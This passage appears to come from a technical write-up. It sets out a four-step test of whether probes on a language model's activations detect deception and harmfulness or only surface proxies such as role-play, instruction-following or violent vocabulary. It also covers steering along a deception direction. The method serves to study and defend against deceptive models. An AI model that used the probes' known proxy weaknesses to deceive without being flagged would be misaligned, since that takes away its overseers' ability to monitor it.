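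Steering can also damage the text a model writes. In the fine-tuning study with reworded questions, many of the steered answers the researcher inspected were strings of repeated words. This damage, along with having only 60 answers per condition, made the measured changes in honesty hard to interpret.

### A test sequence

The developer could test a representation in four steps:

1. Fix the probe, its layer and its cut-off, then measure its AUC and false-positive rate on the trusted set. Compare it with a classifier that uses only word counts. If the word counts do equally well, the test is too easy to show that the probe detects more than vocabulary.

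2. For each suspected proxy, compare deceptive texts that lack it with honest texts that contain it. An AUC below 0.5 on this comparison means that the probe follows the proxy more than deception. With 100 texts of each kind, the margin of error is about 0.04 for an AUC of 0.90. For deception, the proxies should include role-play, following an instruction and improbable answers. For harmfulness, the harmless texts should include violent vocabulary and useless fake instructions, and the harmful ones should be calmly worded.

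3. Leave out whole datasets in turn and reword the texts that remain. Look at the worst result as well as the average. Where the probe fails, recheck the labels and train a new probe on checked examples of that kind. If the new probe works, add such examples to the original training data. If it fails too, try other layers and non-linear probes before concluding that the model lacks a usable representation.

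4. Add and subtract the difference between the average activations of checked deceptive and honest answers, and count lies on questions that the model can answer. Include cases with no instruction to deceive. Repeat the test with random directions of the same length, and check that the answers remain fluent and that the model can still write fiction.

A probe that passes the first three steps but not the fourth may still be good enough for monitoring, but not for steering. If the developer plans to delete the representation, the fourth step should also include deleting it and then trying again to elicit deception, both before and after a short period of further training.
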